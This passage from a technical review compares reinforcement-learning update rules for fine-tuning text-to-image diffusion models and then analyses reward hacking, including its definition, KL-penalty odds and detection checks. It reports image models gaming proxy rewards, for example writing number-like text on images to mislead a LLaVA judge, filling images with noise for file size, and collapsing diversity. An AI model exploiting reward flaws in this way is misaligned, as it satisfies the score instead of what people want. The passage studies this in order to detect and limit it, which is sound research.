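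They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model puts colours, shapes and textures on the right objects. The scores below are for prompts not used in training, and the fine-tuned models' scores are averages over three runs.

| Update rule | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 |
| Score function | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 |
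| Score function, average subtracted | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 |
| DDPO with clipping | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 |
| LOOP, 2 images per prompt | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 |
| LOOP, 4 images per prompt | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 |

Even the simplest update rule achieves most of DDPO's improvement. Gupta and colleagues conclude that subtracting the average reward helps, but on these test prompts it clearly helped only with texture.

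LOOP's advantage is harder to interpret because Gupta and colleagues define efficiency by the number of training prompts, and generating and scoring four images per prompt takes four times as much computation as one. With two images per prompt, LOOP did no better than DDPO despite the extra computation. The results support generating more images per prompt when prompts are scarce, but they don't show that LOOP is more efficient for a fixed number of images.

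LOOP also has no KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues cite the DDPO paper as having shown that a penalty makes no difference to performance, but that paper's only relevant experiment was the comparison with DPOK's published scores. Image quality fell substantially when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a penalty, which is a strong reason not to generalise from that comparison.

### Flow-GRPO

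Liu and colleagues brought GRPO to flow-matching models by adding noise to their deterministic sampler during training. Besides allowing exploration, the noise gives each step the Gaussian probability that the ratio $\rho_t$ requires. In a step of size $h$ from noise level $t$,

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\left(v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1\right)+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$$

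Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, $\hat{x}_1$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image, $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of the fresh noise. The sampler removes a little more of the old noise than usual and adds new noise to compensate. With $\sigma_t=0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary deterministic step.

The noise strength is $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where the developer chooses the constant $a$. In the text-rendering experiments, the model explored too little with $a=0.1$, and the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit. Much larger values ruined the images, so the reward fell to zero and training failed.

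The full objective averages the clipped term over the group's images and denoising steps, and subtracts the KL penalty:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Generating the images takes up a large part of the training compute. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally uses 40 steps, but Liu and colleagues trained with 10 and went back to 40 for evaluation. The ten-step images had shifted colours and blurred details. This did little harm because GRPO only ranks images that share the same defects, and an image with four blurry apples still ranks above one with three. In tests without the KL penalty, training with 10 steps ran more than four times as fast as with 40 and reached the same final reward. Cutting to five steps did not consistently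 speed up training further and sometimes slowed it down.

With groups of 24 images, Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall GenEval score from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. Attribute binding rose from 52% to 86% and was the weakest GenEval category after training. A separate run produced the rise in text accuracy from 59% to 92% mentioned earlier. The runs used 24 A800 GPUs and trained a rank-32 LoRA.

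Liu and colleagues also tested simpler rules on groups of the same size. One fine-tuned the model on the best image in each group, and another was reward-weighted regression. A third, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treated the best and worst images as a preference pair and raised the probability of the best relative to the worst. Flow-GRPO beat all of them on GenEval and PickScore. The version of DPO that refreshed its image-generating model every 40 steps came second.

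### Sending the reward's gradient back through the sampler

The rules so far receive one number per image. Many reward functions could provide far more, because ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are neural networks. Automatic differentiation can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect their score, and the chain rule carries that information back to the generator's weights:

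$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}$$

The first factor describes how the image changes with the weights, and the second how the reward changes with the image. A policy gradient estimates the direction that increases the reward by comparing the scores of random variations, while this method calculates it from a single image.

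The first factor is hard to compute because the image depends on the weights through every denoising step. An exact calculation has to keep or recompute the network's intermediate values for all of these steps. With 50 steps and guidance, that means 100 passes through the network. The gradient is also a product of matrices, one per step, and can grow uncontrollably.

ReFL, introduced in the ImageReward paper, avoids backpropagating through the full sampling chain. It runs the sampler to a randomly chosen late step without tracking gradients, estimates the finished image in a single jump, and backpropagates through that jump. DRaFT (Clark et al., 2023) backpropagates through the sampler, over either all of its steps or only the last few.

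Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, call this family of methods highly effective but note that memory demands and exploding gradients limit it to the low-noise steps. These late steps mostly settle fine detail, after the layout has taken shape. Versions limited to these steps should therefore suit rewards for style or finish better than rewards for the number or position of objects.

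The counting reward is also unsuitable because its gradient is usually zero. A detector either counts an apple or doesn't, so a tiny change to a pixel rarely changes the score. The same applies to edit distance and JPEG file size. A developer could substitute a smooth approximation, such as the detector's confidence, but the model would then optimise a different reward.

### Training on re-noised images

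DiffusionNFT also avoids policy gradients, but it doesn't need a differentiable reward. It trains the network on the pre-training task, predicting the velocity from a noised image, but with images the model generated. The rewards determine whether the network learns to move towards each image or away from it.

For each prompt, the program draws a group of images and converts each reward $r$ into a number $q$ between 0 and 1:

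$$q = \frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{Z_c},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

$Z_c$ is a scaling factor, for instance the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts. If it were 0.3, the four apple images would get $q$ values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The program then blends each image with new noise $x_1$, so the correct velocity is $v=x_1-x_0$, and minimises

$$q\,\|v^{+}-v\|^2+(1-q)\,\|v^{-}-v\|^2, \qquad v^{\pm}=v_{\mathrm{old}}\pm\kappa\,(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

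Here $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the images, $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the model in training, and $\kappa$ is a constant, usually 1 or 0.1. The vector $v^{+}$ is the old prediction shifted toward $v_\theta$, and $v^{-}$ is the old prediction shifted equally far in the opposite direction.

While the two models agree, the gradient of this loss with respect to $v_\theta$ is $2\kappa(2q-1)(v_{\mathrm{old}}-v)$. An image with $q=1$ pulls the prediction towards its own velocity, one with $q=0$ pushes it away equally strongly, and one with $q=1/2$ has no effect. The factor $2q-1$ is therefore a clipped advantage. The push away from a bad image stops at a finite distance because the squared error has a minimum.

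When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative half of the loss, the reward collapsed almost immediately. Training was also unstable when they replaced the image-generating model's weights with the new ones after every round. They got better results by blending the old and new weights and making the blend change more slowly as training went on.

DiffusionNFT's loss uses only finished images, so any sampler can generate them. Deterministic samplers worked better than random ones, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. DiffusionNFT also omits classifier-free guidance, halving the number of network passes per step. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started at 0.24 on GenEval, but it reached 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations. Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO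 in wall-clock time across four single-reward tasks.

DiffusionNFT's developers made these measurements themselves, and its speed advantage comes from the combined effect of the loss, the sampler and the absence of guidance. Their results with several rewards are even weaker evidence about the loss. One DiffusionNFT model, trained on five rewards, scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text and 23.80 on PickScore. The Flow-GRPO models in the same table each trained on a single reward, and the one trained on PickScore scored 0.54 on GenEval, below the untuned model's 0.63. Much of the difference between the DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO scores could come from the choice of rewards.

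Zheng and colleagues also argue that policy gradients can make the model a worse denoiser. A policy gradient rewards any sequence of steps that ends in a high-scoring image, even if the network's predictions no longer match the relation between noisy and clean images that it learned in pre-training. The concern is reasonable in theory, but Flow-GRPO trained with ten random steps and kept its gains at 40, including in sample images from a deterministic sampler, so any damage there was too small to spoil the results.

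*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts the DiffusionNFT loss to models that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path and can therefore generate an image in one or a few steps.

### Which denoising step earned the reward

DDPO and Flow-GRPO give every denoising step for an image the same advantage. If an image of wolves scores below average because of a badly drawn muzzle, the update also discourages the early steps that produced a good layout. Averaging over many images corrects such mistakes slowly, because each step accounts for little of the variation in the score. If 50 steps contributed equally and independently, each would account for 2% of it.

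Reward models learn from finished pictures and are unreliable on half-denoised ones, so scoring the intermediate images is not a reliable remedy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, instead changed which denoising steps the algorithm trains at a time and which images it compares. Their method, B2-DiffuRL, works with DDPO and several other update rules.

Training begins with only the last few denoising steps. The sampler runs to the start of that interval, then finishes the same partly denoised image several times with different noise. The algorithm keeps the best and worst results if the best scored above average and the worst below. Both share every earlier step, so the difference between their scores must come from the steps being trained. As training continues, the interval extends to earlier steps until it covers the whole denoising process.

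Branching should also discourage the drift towards cartoons that Black and colleagues observed. Two branches from the same partly denoised image usually share a style, so the comparison depends on other differences between them.

Hu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 denoising steps. Their reward was CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt. B2-DiffuRL scored higher than DDPO for nearly all of training on three types of prompt, and 80 human raters preferred its images for their fit to the prompt.

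B2-DiffuRL also lost less diversity than DDPO. Hu and colleagues measured diversity with the inception score, which is higher when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. On prompts about animals doing things, the score fell from 1.318 to 1.289 with DDPO but only to 1.313 with B2-DiffuRL. On the other two prompt types, B2-DiffuRL avoided only about a third and a quarter of the drop seen with DDPO. The inception score is a crude measure of diversity, since two very different pictures of a bear can get the same label.

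The method assigns credit to an interval of denoising steps rather than to a single step. By the end of training, the interval covers every step and the branches share only their starting noise. The early steps, which determine how many wolves appear in the image, therefore get the least precise signal.

Among the other update rules, reward gradients calculate each step's contribution directly, but only for the steps they pass through. DiffusionNFT trains on the finished image at newly sampled noise levels, so it doesn't need to assign credit to the random choices made while generating it. But it still uses one score for the whole image, so it can't separate a good layout from a bad muzzle either.

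### Memory, speed and exposure to hacking

| Method | Needs a differentiable reward | Main demands on memory | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | No | The model and its finished images | Gains less per scored image than DDPO |
| DDPO and LOOP | No | The model, the reward model and the denoising paths | LOOP generates and scores K images per prompt |
| Flow-GRPO | No | As for DDPO, plus a reference model for the KL penalty | Over 4 times faster with 10 training steps than with 40 |
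| ReFL and DRaFT | Yes | Intermediate values for every step the gradient passes through | More information per image, but each step adds cost |
| DiffusionNFT | No | The model, an older copy and finished images | 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO in its developers' tests |

The memory differences are smaller in practice than they look. Gupta and colleagues count three networks in memory for PPO-style training: the current model, a reference copy and the reward model. With LoRA, the program can switch off the added weights and use the base model as the reference, so it doesn't need a second full copy. Denoising paths also take little memory to store, about 3 megabytes for a 50-step path in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 512 by 512 pixels. Only backpropagating through a long chain of steps can require more memory than ordinary hardware has.

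The evidence on reward hacking is thinner, because none of these papers compares image quality across the update rules at the same reward. All the rules optimise the same proxy reward, and a more effective rule will usually start exploiting the proxy's flaws sooner. Reward gradients are probably the riskiest, since they follow the reward model's response to individual pixels, even where that response has nothing to do with what people see. DiffusionNFT's core loss ties the model to a recent copy of itself, which slows the drift from the base model but doesn't limit how far it goes. The KL penalty in Flow-GRPO counteracts that drift, and Liu and colleagues' results with and without it suggest that the penalty matters more for image quality than the choice between these algorithms.

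For rewards based on counting or text recognition, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty is the safer choice, because its developers tested it with and without the penalty on several measures of image quality. DiffusionNFT is worth trying when computing time is the main constraint. Reward gradients are best suited to differentiable rewards for style or finish, provided someone checks the images often. If training stalls because good and bad images differ in too many ways at once, a team can add Hu and colleagues' branched sampling to its existing policy-gradient set-up.

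## How reward hacking arises and how to recognise it

Every update rule described so far raises the proxy reward without using any information about why an image scored well. Training therefore also makes images more common when they are of a kind that the scorer rates highly by mistake. To call the result reward hacking, one has to specify the baseline against which the images are worse.

### A formal definition

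He and colleagues adapt a definition from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward, $R$ the true reward (what people actually want from the image), and $J(\pi,R)$ the average of $R$ over images drawn from model $\pi$. The proxy is hackable with respect to the reference model if

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\tilde R).$$

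By this definition, reward hacking occurs when at least one of the models with the highest possible proxy reward makes worse images than the reference model. A model that improved and then lost half of its improvement still makes better images than the reference model, so it doesn't count as hacking, although the developer would prefer the earlier checkpoint.

The definition concerns perfect optimisation, which no real run achieves. It can show that a proxy is unsafe to maximise, but not whether a particular run has gone wrong. Nobody can compute $R$ either, so every practical test uses a substitute for it.

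The original definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, a condition He and colleagues leave out. Laidlaw and colleagues use traffic control as one example. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. A policy trained to increase speed has hacked this proxy if commutes end up longer than they were with human drivers.

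The condition matters for rewards like file size. File size isn't meant to measure picture quality, so a model that fills its images with noise to make the files larger has done what the developer asked for. But a developer who rewards text accuracy uses the score as a proxy for a good picture with legible text.

### How a KL penalty changes the odds

For a single prompt, KL-penalised training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

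$$\sum_x p(x)\,\tilde R(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}.$$

The reward can be written as $\beta\log e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}$, which lets the two sums merge:

$$-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator doesn't sum to one over all images. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into a proper distribution,

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta},$$

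and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence is zero when $p=p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only maximum. This is the solution from Uehara and colleagues quoted earlier.

For any two images, $Z$ cancels. If $\Delta\tilde R$ is the first image's proxy reward minus the second's, then

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=e^{\Delta\tilde R/\beta}\cdot\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}.$$

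Suppose two images are equally likely before fine-tuning and their proxy rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds become 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring image. With $\beta=0.01$, they become about 22,000 to 1. The formula doesn't include the true reward, so the odds are the same whichever image people prefer. In the earlier example of a bird above a scissors, HPS scored the flawed image 0.0193 higher than the clean one. With $\beta=0.01$, a model that had drawn the two equally often would end up drawing the flawed one about seven times as often as the clean one.

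*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on language models, derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every output the reference model could produce keeps a non-zero probability. The probability does stay above zero, but it can be so low that users will almost never see the output, as with an image whose odds are 1 to 22,000.

A made-up example shows how quality can rise and then fall. For some prompt, the untuned model draws an ordinary picture 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time, and a strange one that the proxy overrates once in a thousand images. The proxy scores are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The formula then gives these results:

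| Penalty strength β | Ordinary | Good | Strange | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 68% | 2% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 91% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The proxy reward rises from row to row, so that column doesn't show where the images start to get worse. At $\beta=0.02$ the true reward is already below the untuned model's. The proxy still satisfies Laidlaw and colleagues' condition, since its correlation with the true reward is 0.96 among the untuned model's images. The strange picture is too rare among those images to affect the correlation.

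There is a general rule behind this. If $\lambda=1/\beta$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{p^*}(R,\tilde R).$$

As the penalty weakens, the average true reward rises while the true reward and the proxy are positively correlated across the tuned model's images, and falls once the correlation becomes negative. A reward model's accuracy on the untuned model's images is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform late in training.

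### Images unlike the reward model's training data

A kind of image that generators almost never produce is also unlikely to appear in the data used to train the reward model. The reward model has to extrapolate on such images, so it will score some too low and others too high. Fine-tuning then makes only the overrated ones more common.

Black and colleagues found a clear case of reward hacking when they trained a model on prompts asking for a specific number of animals, with LLaVA judging the result. The model began to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Misleading a vision-language model about a picture's contents with such lettering is known as a typographic attack.

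Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, expect the least accurate reward models to be the easiest to exploit. They measured how often four reward models picked the image that people preferred. CLIP did so 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT (a newer measure of how well an image fits its prompt) 87.6%, and HP (a newer preference model) 88.5%. Their expectation is reasonable, but given the covariance rule, accuracy on existing images doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise.

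Ba and colleagues also argue that prompts have different reward ceilings. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts with ICT and found that the highest score differed from prompt to prompt. They argue that training all prompts towards one global target causes hacking on those with low ceilings. But the loss they criticise is a constant minus the reward, and the constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the target itself can't be the cause. There is still a related problem, because training continues on a prompt after its images score as high as good images can, and from then on only an exploit will raise the score.

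### Small differences made large

On a prompt like that, the scores in a group are also likely to be close together, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies the small differences between them. Four images with rewards of 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The four apple images in the previous section got the same advantages, but their rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage.

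Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, show that the normalised advantage is a biased estimate of the true one. It is roughly the true advantage multiplied by $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores. The largest boost therefore goes to prompts whose scores vary least, which offer the least to learn from.

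The division also weakens the KL penalty. If $\sigma$ stayed fixed, training would tend towards odds of $\exp(\Delta\tilde R/(\beta\sigma))$, where $\Delta\tilde R$ is the difference between the two rewards. A $\sigma$ of 0.001 would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 1,000, so the $\beta$ in a GRPO configuration file can't be used directly in the odds formula.

Magnifying small, consistent biases does more harm than magnifying random noise, whose effects mostly cancel over many groups. If four images are equally good but the reward model gives slightly higher scores to saturated colours, the most saturated image gets the full advantage of 1.34, and the same happens for the next prompt.

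Late denoising steps may contribute to reward hacking, since they get the same reward as the other steps but can change little except fine detail. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that training these steps mostly amplifies details to suit the reward model. They replaced the reward in early and late steps with other objectives. At about the same aesthetic score, their model ranked first or second of seven fine-tuned models on all twelve other metrics. However, their objective for the late steps penalises distance from the untuned model's output. This is a form of regularisation and could explain much of the benefit, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reward from those steps.

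### Fewer kinds of image

Suppose one model generates a hundred different images for a prompt, with scores from 0.85 to 0.90, and another generates only the image that scores 0.90. The second model has the higher average reward, so the objective favours it. A reward that scores one image at a time can't measure variety, which is a property of a set of images.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward and that a KL penalty only opposes it, so diversity can disappear even when the proxy is accurate. The argument is not specific to image models. He et al. reproduced the effect with a small network trained to generate points in several clusters. When the penalty was weak, the network trained with DDPO stopped generating points in some of the high-reward clusters and concentrated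 on the others.

Whether a loss of variety counts as reward hacking depends on what users want. Someone who asks for a single logo may not care that the model always draws the same one, but someone who asks for four options will.

### What hacked images look like

Black and colleagues' file-size experiments, in which models removed backgrounds or added noise, are still among the most vivid examples of reward hacking. In an appendix on over-optimisation, they report that the model rewarded for large files eventually produced nothing but noise.

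They had no general way to prevent this, so for each method they picked by hand the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate, and used it for the sample pictures in the paper. The samples therefore don't show what happens if training continues past that point.

He et al. measured the damage more systematically. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty in three separate runs: GRPO on text accuracy for 600 steps, GRPO on GenEval for 2,000 steps, and DiffusionNFT on GenEval for 400 steps. They computed the held-out metrics on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, generating four images per prompt. In the table, CLIPScore measures prompt match and HPSv3 measures human preference, as described earlier.

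Diversity is the average distance between images drawn for the same prompt. DINOv3, a vision network, turns each image into a vector $e_i$, and

$$\mathrm{Div}=\mathrm{mean}_{i\neq j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{|e_i||e_j|}\right).$$

It is zero when all the vectors point the same way. The published values appear to be multiplied by 100.

| Metric | Untuned | Text reward, GRPO | GenEval reward, GRPO | GenEval reward, DiffusionNFT |
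|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | **0.93** | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.95** | **0.94** |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 | 4.23 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 | 21.85 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 | 28.8 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 | 5.66 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 | 11.78 |

Bold marks the score that each run optimised. In all three runs, that score rose steeply while the aesthetic score, all three preference scores and diversity fell. The text run, which trained the model to spell correctly, also lost eleven points on GenEval, so the model got worse at drawing the right objects. The sample images from the GenEval run have noise, blurred backgrounds and ripples along sharp edges.

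None of these scores comes from a human judge, and the table has no error bars. But the preference and aesthetic scores agree with each other and with the sample images, so the evidence of reward hacking is strong.

The two GenEval runs used different update rules and reached nearly the same reward. DiffusionNFT took a fifth as many steps as the other rule, but its HPSv3 score and diversity fell further. With one run of each, this is only suggestive, but it does not support the idea that a faster rule does less harm.

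He and colleagues then repeated both GRPO runs without dividing by the standard deviation. HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32 in the text run and from 6.73 to 6.91 in the GenEval run, which recovers 13% and 6% of the loss. This normalisation was evidently a minor cause here. It could matter more for preference models, because their scores for similar images can be very close, whereas GenEval rewards differ by larger steps or not at all.

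Preference models tend to cause a different kind of damage. When He and colleagues trained FLUX.1 Dev on HPSv2, the version tuned with Flow-GRPO added unrequested details, even with a KL penalty. Sun and colleagues trained the same base model on a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP, using DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image generators. The trained model rendered the prompt "A monster coming out of a cellphone screen" with heavy, pixelated stylisation and gave a railway scene exaggerated contrast.

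The tuned model's GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and its counting score from 0.74 to 0.52. Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on the same two rewards in a different ratio, improved from 0.42 to 0.51. A developer who tests a reward on a small model to save money could easily miss the problem.

### Checking with held-out metrics

The easiest check is to score the model regularly on held-out metrics. The developer should measure the untuned model first and use prompts from outside the training set. If the developer later uses a metric to pick the best checkpoint, that metric has become part of the optimisation and no longer counts as held out.

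In He and colleagues' table, CLIPScore rose in both GenEval runs, and it rose most in the run where HPSv3 fell furthest. Anyone relying on CLIPScore alone would have concluded that the model had improved.

A more accurate metric doesn't necessarily solve this. Ba and colleagues trained a model on CLIP alone and tracked three other scores. The table gives the change from the untuned model.

| Metric | After 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
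|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (training reward) | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

ICT predicts human preferences almost as well as HP does, yet the ICT score rose while the HP score fell. Like CLIP, ICT measures how well the image fits the prompt, so the same changes tend to raise both scores.

Held-out metrics should therefore come from different families, such as one for prompt match, one for preference and one for technical quality. PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor are all built on CLIP, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated models. Even unrelated metrics can miss the same flaws, and most of them miss distorted objects.

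The measured damage can also depend on the benchmark. Sun and colleagues' DanceGRPO model lost twelve points on GenEval but less than half a point (from 61.08 to 60.64) on the short prompts of UniGenBench++, where Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the images on ten dimensions. That small overall loss combined a gain of ten points on logical reasoning with losses of about ten points each on style and text.

Averaging over images can also hide large losses on a minority of them. If 90 out of 100 images gain 0.1 on a metric and the other ten lose 0.5, the average still rises by 0.04. Ba and colleagues suggest comparing each image with its baseline. Their joint domination rate is the share of images that score better than baseline on every chosen metric, and their joint collapse rate is the share that score worse on all of them.

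The collapse rate is useful for detecting reward hacking only when it covers held-out metrics alone. A hacked image has a higher proxy reward by definition, so it can never count as collapsed if the training reward is one of the metrics. Both the collapse rate and the share of images that improve on every metric shrink as metrics are added. If four metrics moved up or down independently and at random, about 6% of images would improve on all four, compared with 25% for two metrics. Ba and colleagues' best results were 17.1% for four metrics and 48.0% for two, so they are closer than they look.

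Methods should be compared at the same proxy reward score, because otherwise a method that has barely trained will look safe from reward hacking. Yan and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then compared the other scores. These included LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images, used here to measure diversity.

| Model | Aesthetic score (trained) | ImageReward | HPS | LPIPS | Inception score |
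|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.51 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 0.646 | 30.31 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 0.601 | 26.17 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 0.643 | 28.18 |
| B2-DiffuRL | 6.03 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 0.647 | 26.21 |

DDPO raised its aesthetic score but scored lower in every other column. B2-DiffuRL, the branching method described earlier, reached the same aesthetic score with a higher ImageReward score and almost no change in HPS. The damage therefore depends on more than how far the proxy reward has risen.

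### Checking diversity for each prompt

To measure diversity, the developer generates several images for each prompt from different starting noise and computes the average distance between them, as He and colleagues did. Comparing images across prompts would not work, because a model that always generates the same image for a given prompt still produces a varied collection.

The result depends on the measure. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, B2-DiffuRL left LPIPS unchanged but lowered the inception score substantially, from 30.3 to 26.2. It is safer to use two measures and look at grids of images when their results differ.

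Diversity can fall for a harmless reason. If an untuned model draws between two and seven apples when asked for four, training it to draw the right number makes its images less varied. A rise in diversity can also be misleading, since random artifacts make images less alike. And a shift that affects every picture equally, such as the drift towards cartoons in Black and colleagues' experiments, can leave the distances between images for one prompt almost unchanged.

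### Looking at the same prompts and seeds over time

Developers can often spot an exploit for which no metric exists by comparing images generated from the same prompts throughout training. They choose a few dozen prompts and a random seed for each, then generate the same set of images at every checkpoint. The seed must fix both the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds at each step, so that any change in the images comes from the weights. Black et al. and He et al. both published such sequences, which make the gradual change of style or loss of quality easy to follow.

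The writing on the turtle picture is easy to see, but LLaVA's score did not indicate a problem. However, Ba and colleagues caution that images in the early stages of hacking differ only slightly from normal ones, and that training is hard to recover once the signs are obvious. It helps to compare each panel with the untuned model's rather than the previous checkpoint's, because small changes are easy to get used to.

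The panel's main weakness is that it is small. If 1% of a model's images are badly broken, a panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. It takes around 300 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With only one seed per prompt, the panel also cannot show how much the images for a given prompt vary.

### Asking people to compare

Ba and colleagues define reward hacking by human judgement, so asking people to compare images directly comes closest to measuring it. Raters see two images made from the same prompt and seed, one from the untuned model and one from the tuned model, in random order and without labels. Yan and colleagues matched prompts and seeds in their user study, which compared models trained on PickScore.

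About 400 independent comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within five percentage points. With 100, the margin is ten points, which is larger than many improvements that papers report. The average can hide failures here too, so the win rate should also be broken down by prompt type.

Human raters are biased too. At a quick glance, they may prefer a saturated, polished image to a plainer one that follows the prompt better, and preference models are trained on choices like these. Asking raters separately which image fits the prompt and which has visible defects reduces the influence of polish. Raters who see one pair at a time also can't tell whether a model has become repetitive, so they need to see a grid of images from each model for the same prompt.

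Human comparisons are slow, so the automatic checks should trigger them. If a held-out metric or the diversity measure starts to fall while the proxy reward is still rising, the most informative comparison is between the current checkpoint and both the untuned model and the checkpoint from just before the fall. If people prefer the untuned model to the current checkpoint, the model is reward hacking in He and colleagues' sense. If they prefer only the earlier checkpoint, training has gone on too long, though the model is still better than it was at the start.

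## How to limit reward hacking, and what each remedy costs

With early stopping, the developer goes back to the last good checkpoint when checks show that the images have started to get worse. This needs no extra training, and Black and colleagues relied on it. But the model misses any gains from later training, and someone has to notice the damage in time. The other remedies change the training so that the proxy reward can rise further before the images get worse.

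### The KL penalty

At each denoising step, the KL penalty depends on the distance between the tuned and reference models' means. For a flow-matching sampler with step size $h$, Liu and colleagues express the divergence through the two predicted velocities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$$

To compute this, the program runs the reference model on every noisy image that the tuned model produces during training, which adds an extra pass through the network at each step.

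With Liu and colleagues' noise schedule, $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, the factor in front of the squared difference is proportional to $(1-t)/t$. This ratio is 0.11 at $t=0.9$, when the image is mostly noise, and 9 at $t=0.1$. For steps of equal size, the same difference is therefore penalised 81 times as heavily near the end of denoising as near the start. This should leave the model fairly free to rearrange objects but not to change textures, which suits rewards for counting and position.

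Liu and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training. They chose 0.04 for the GenEval and text rewards and 0.01 for PickScore. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
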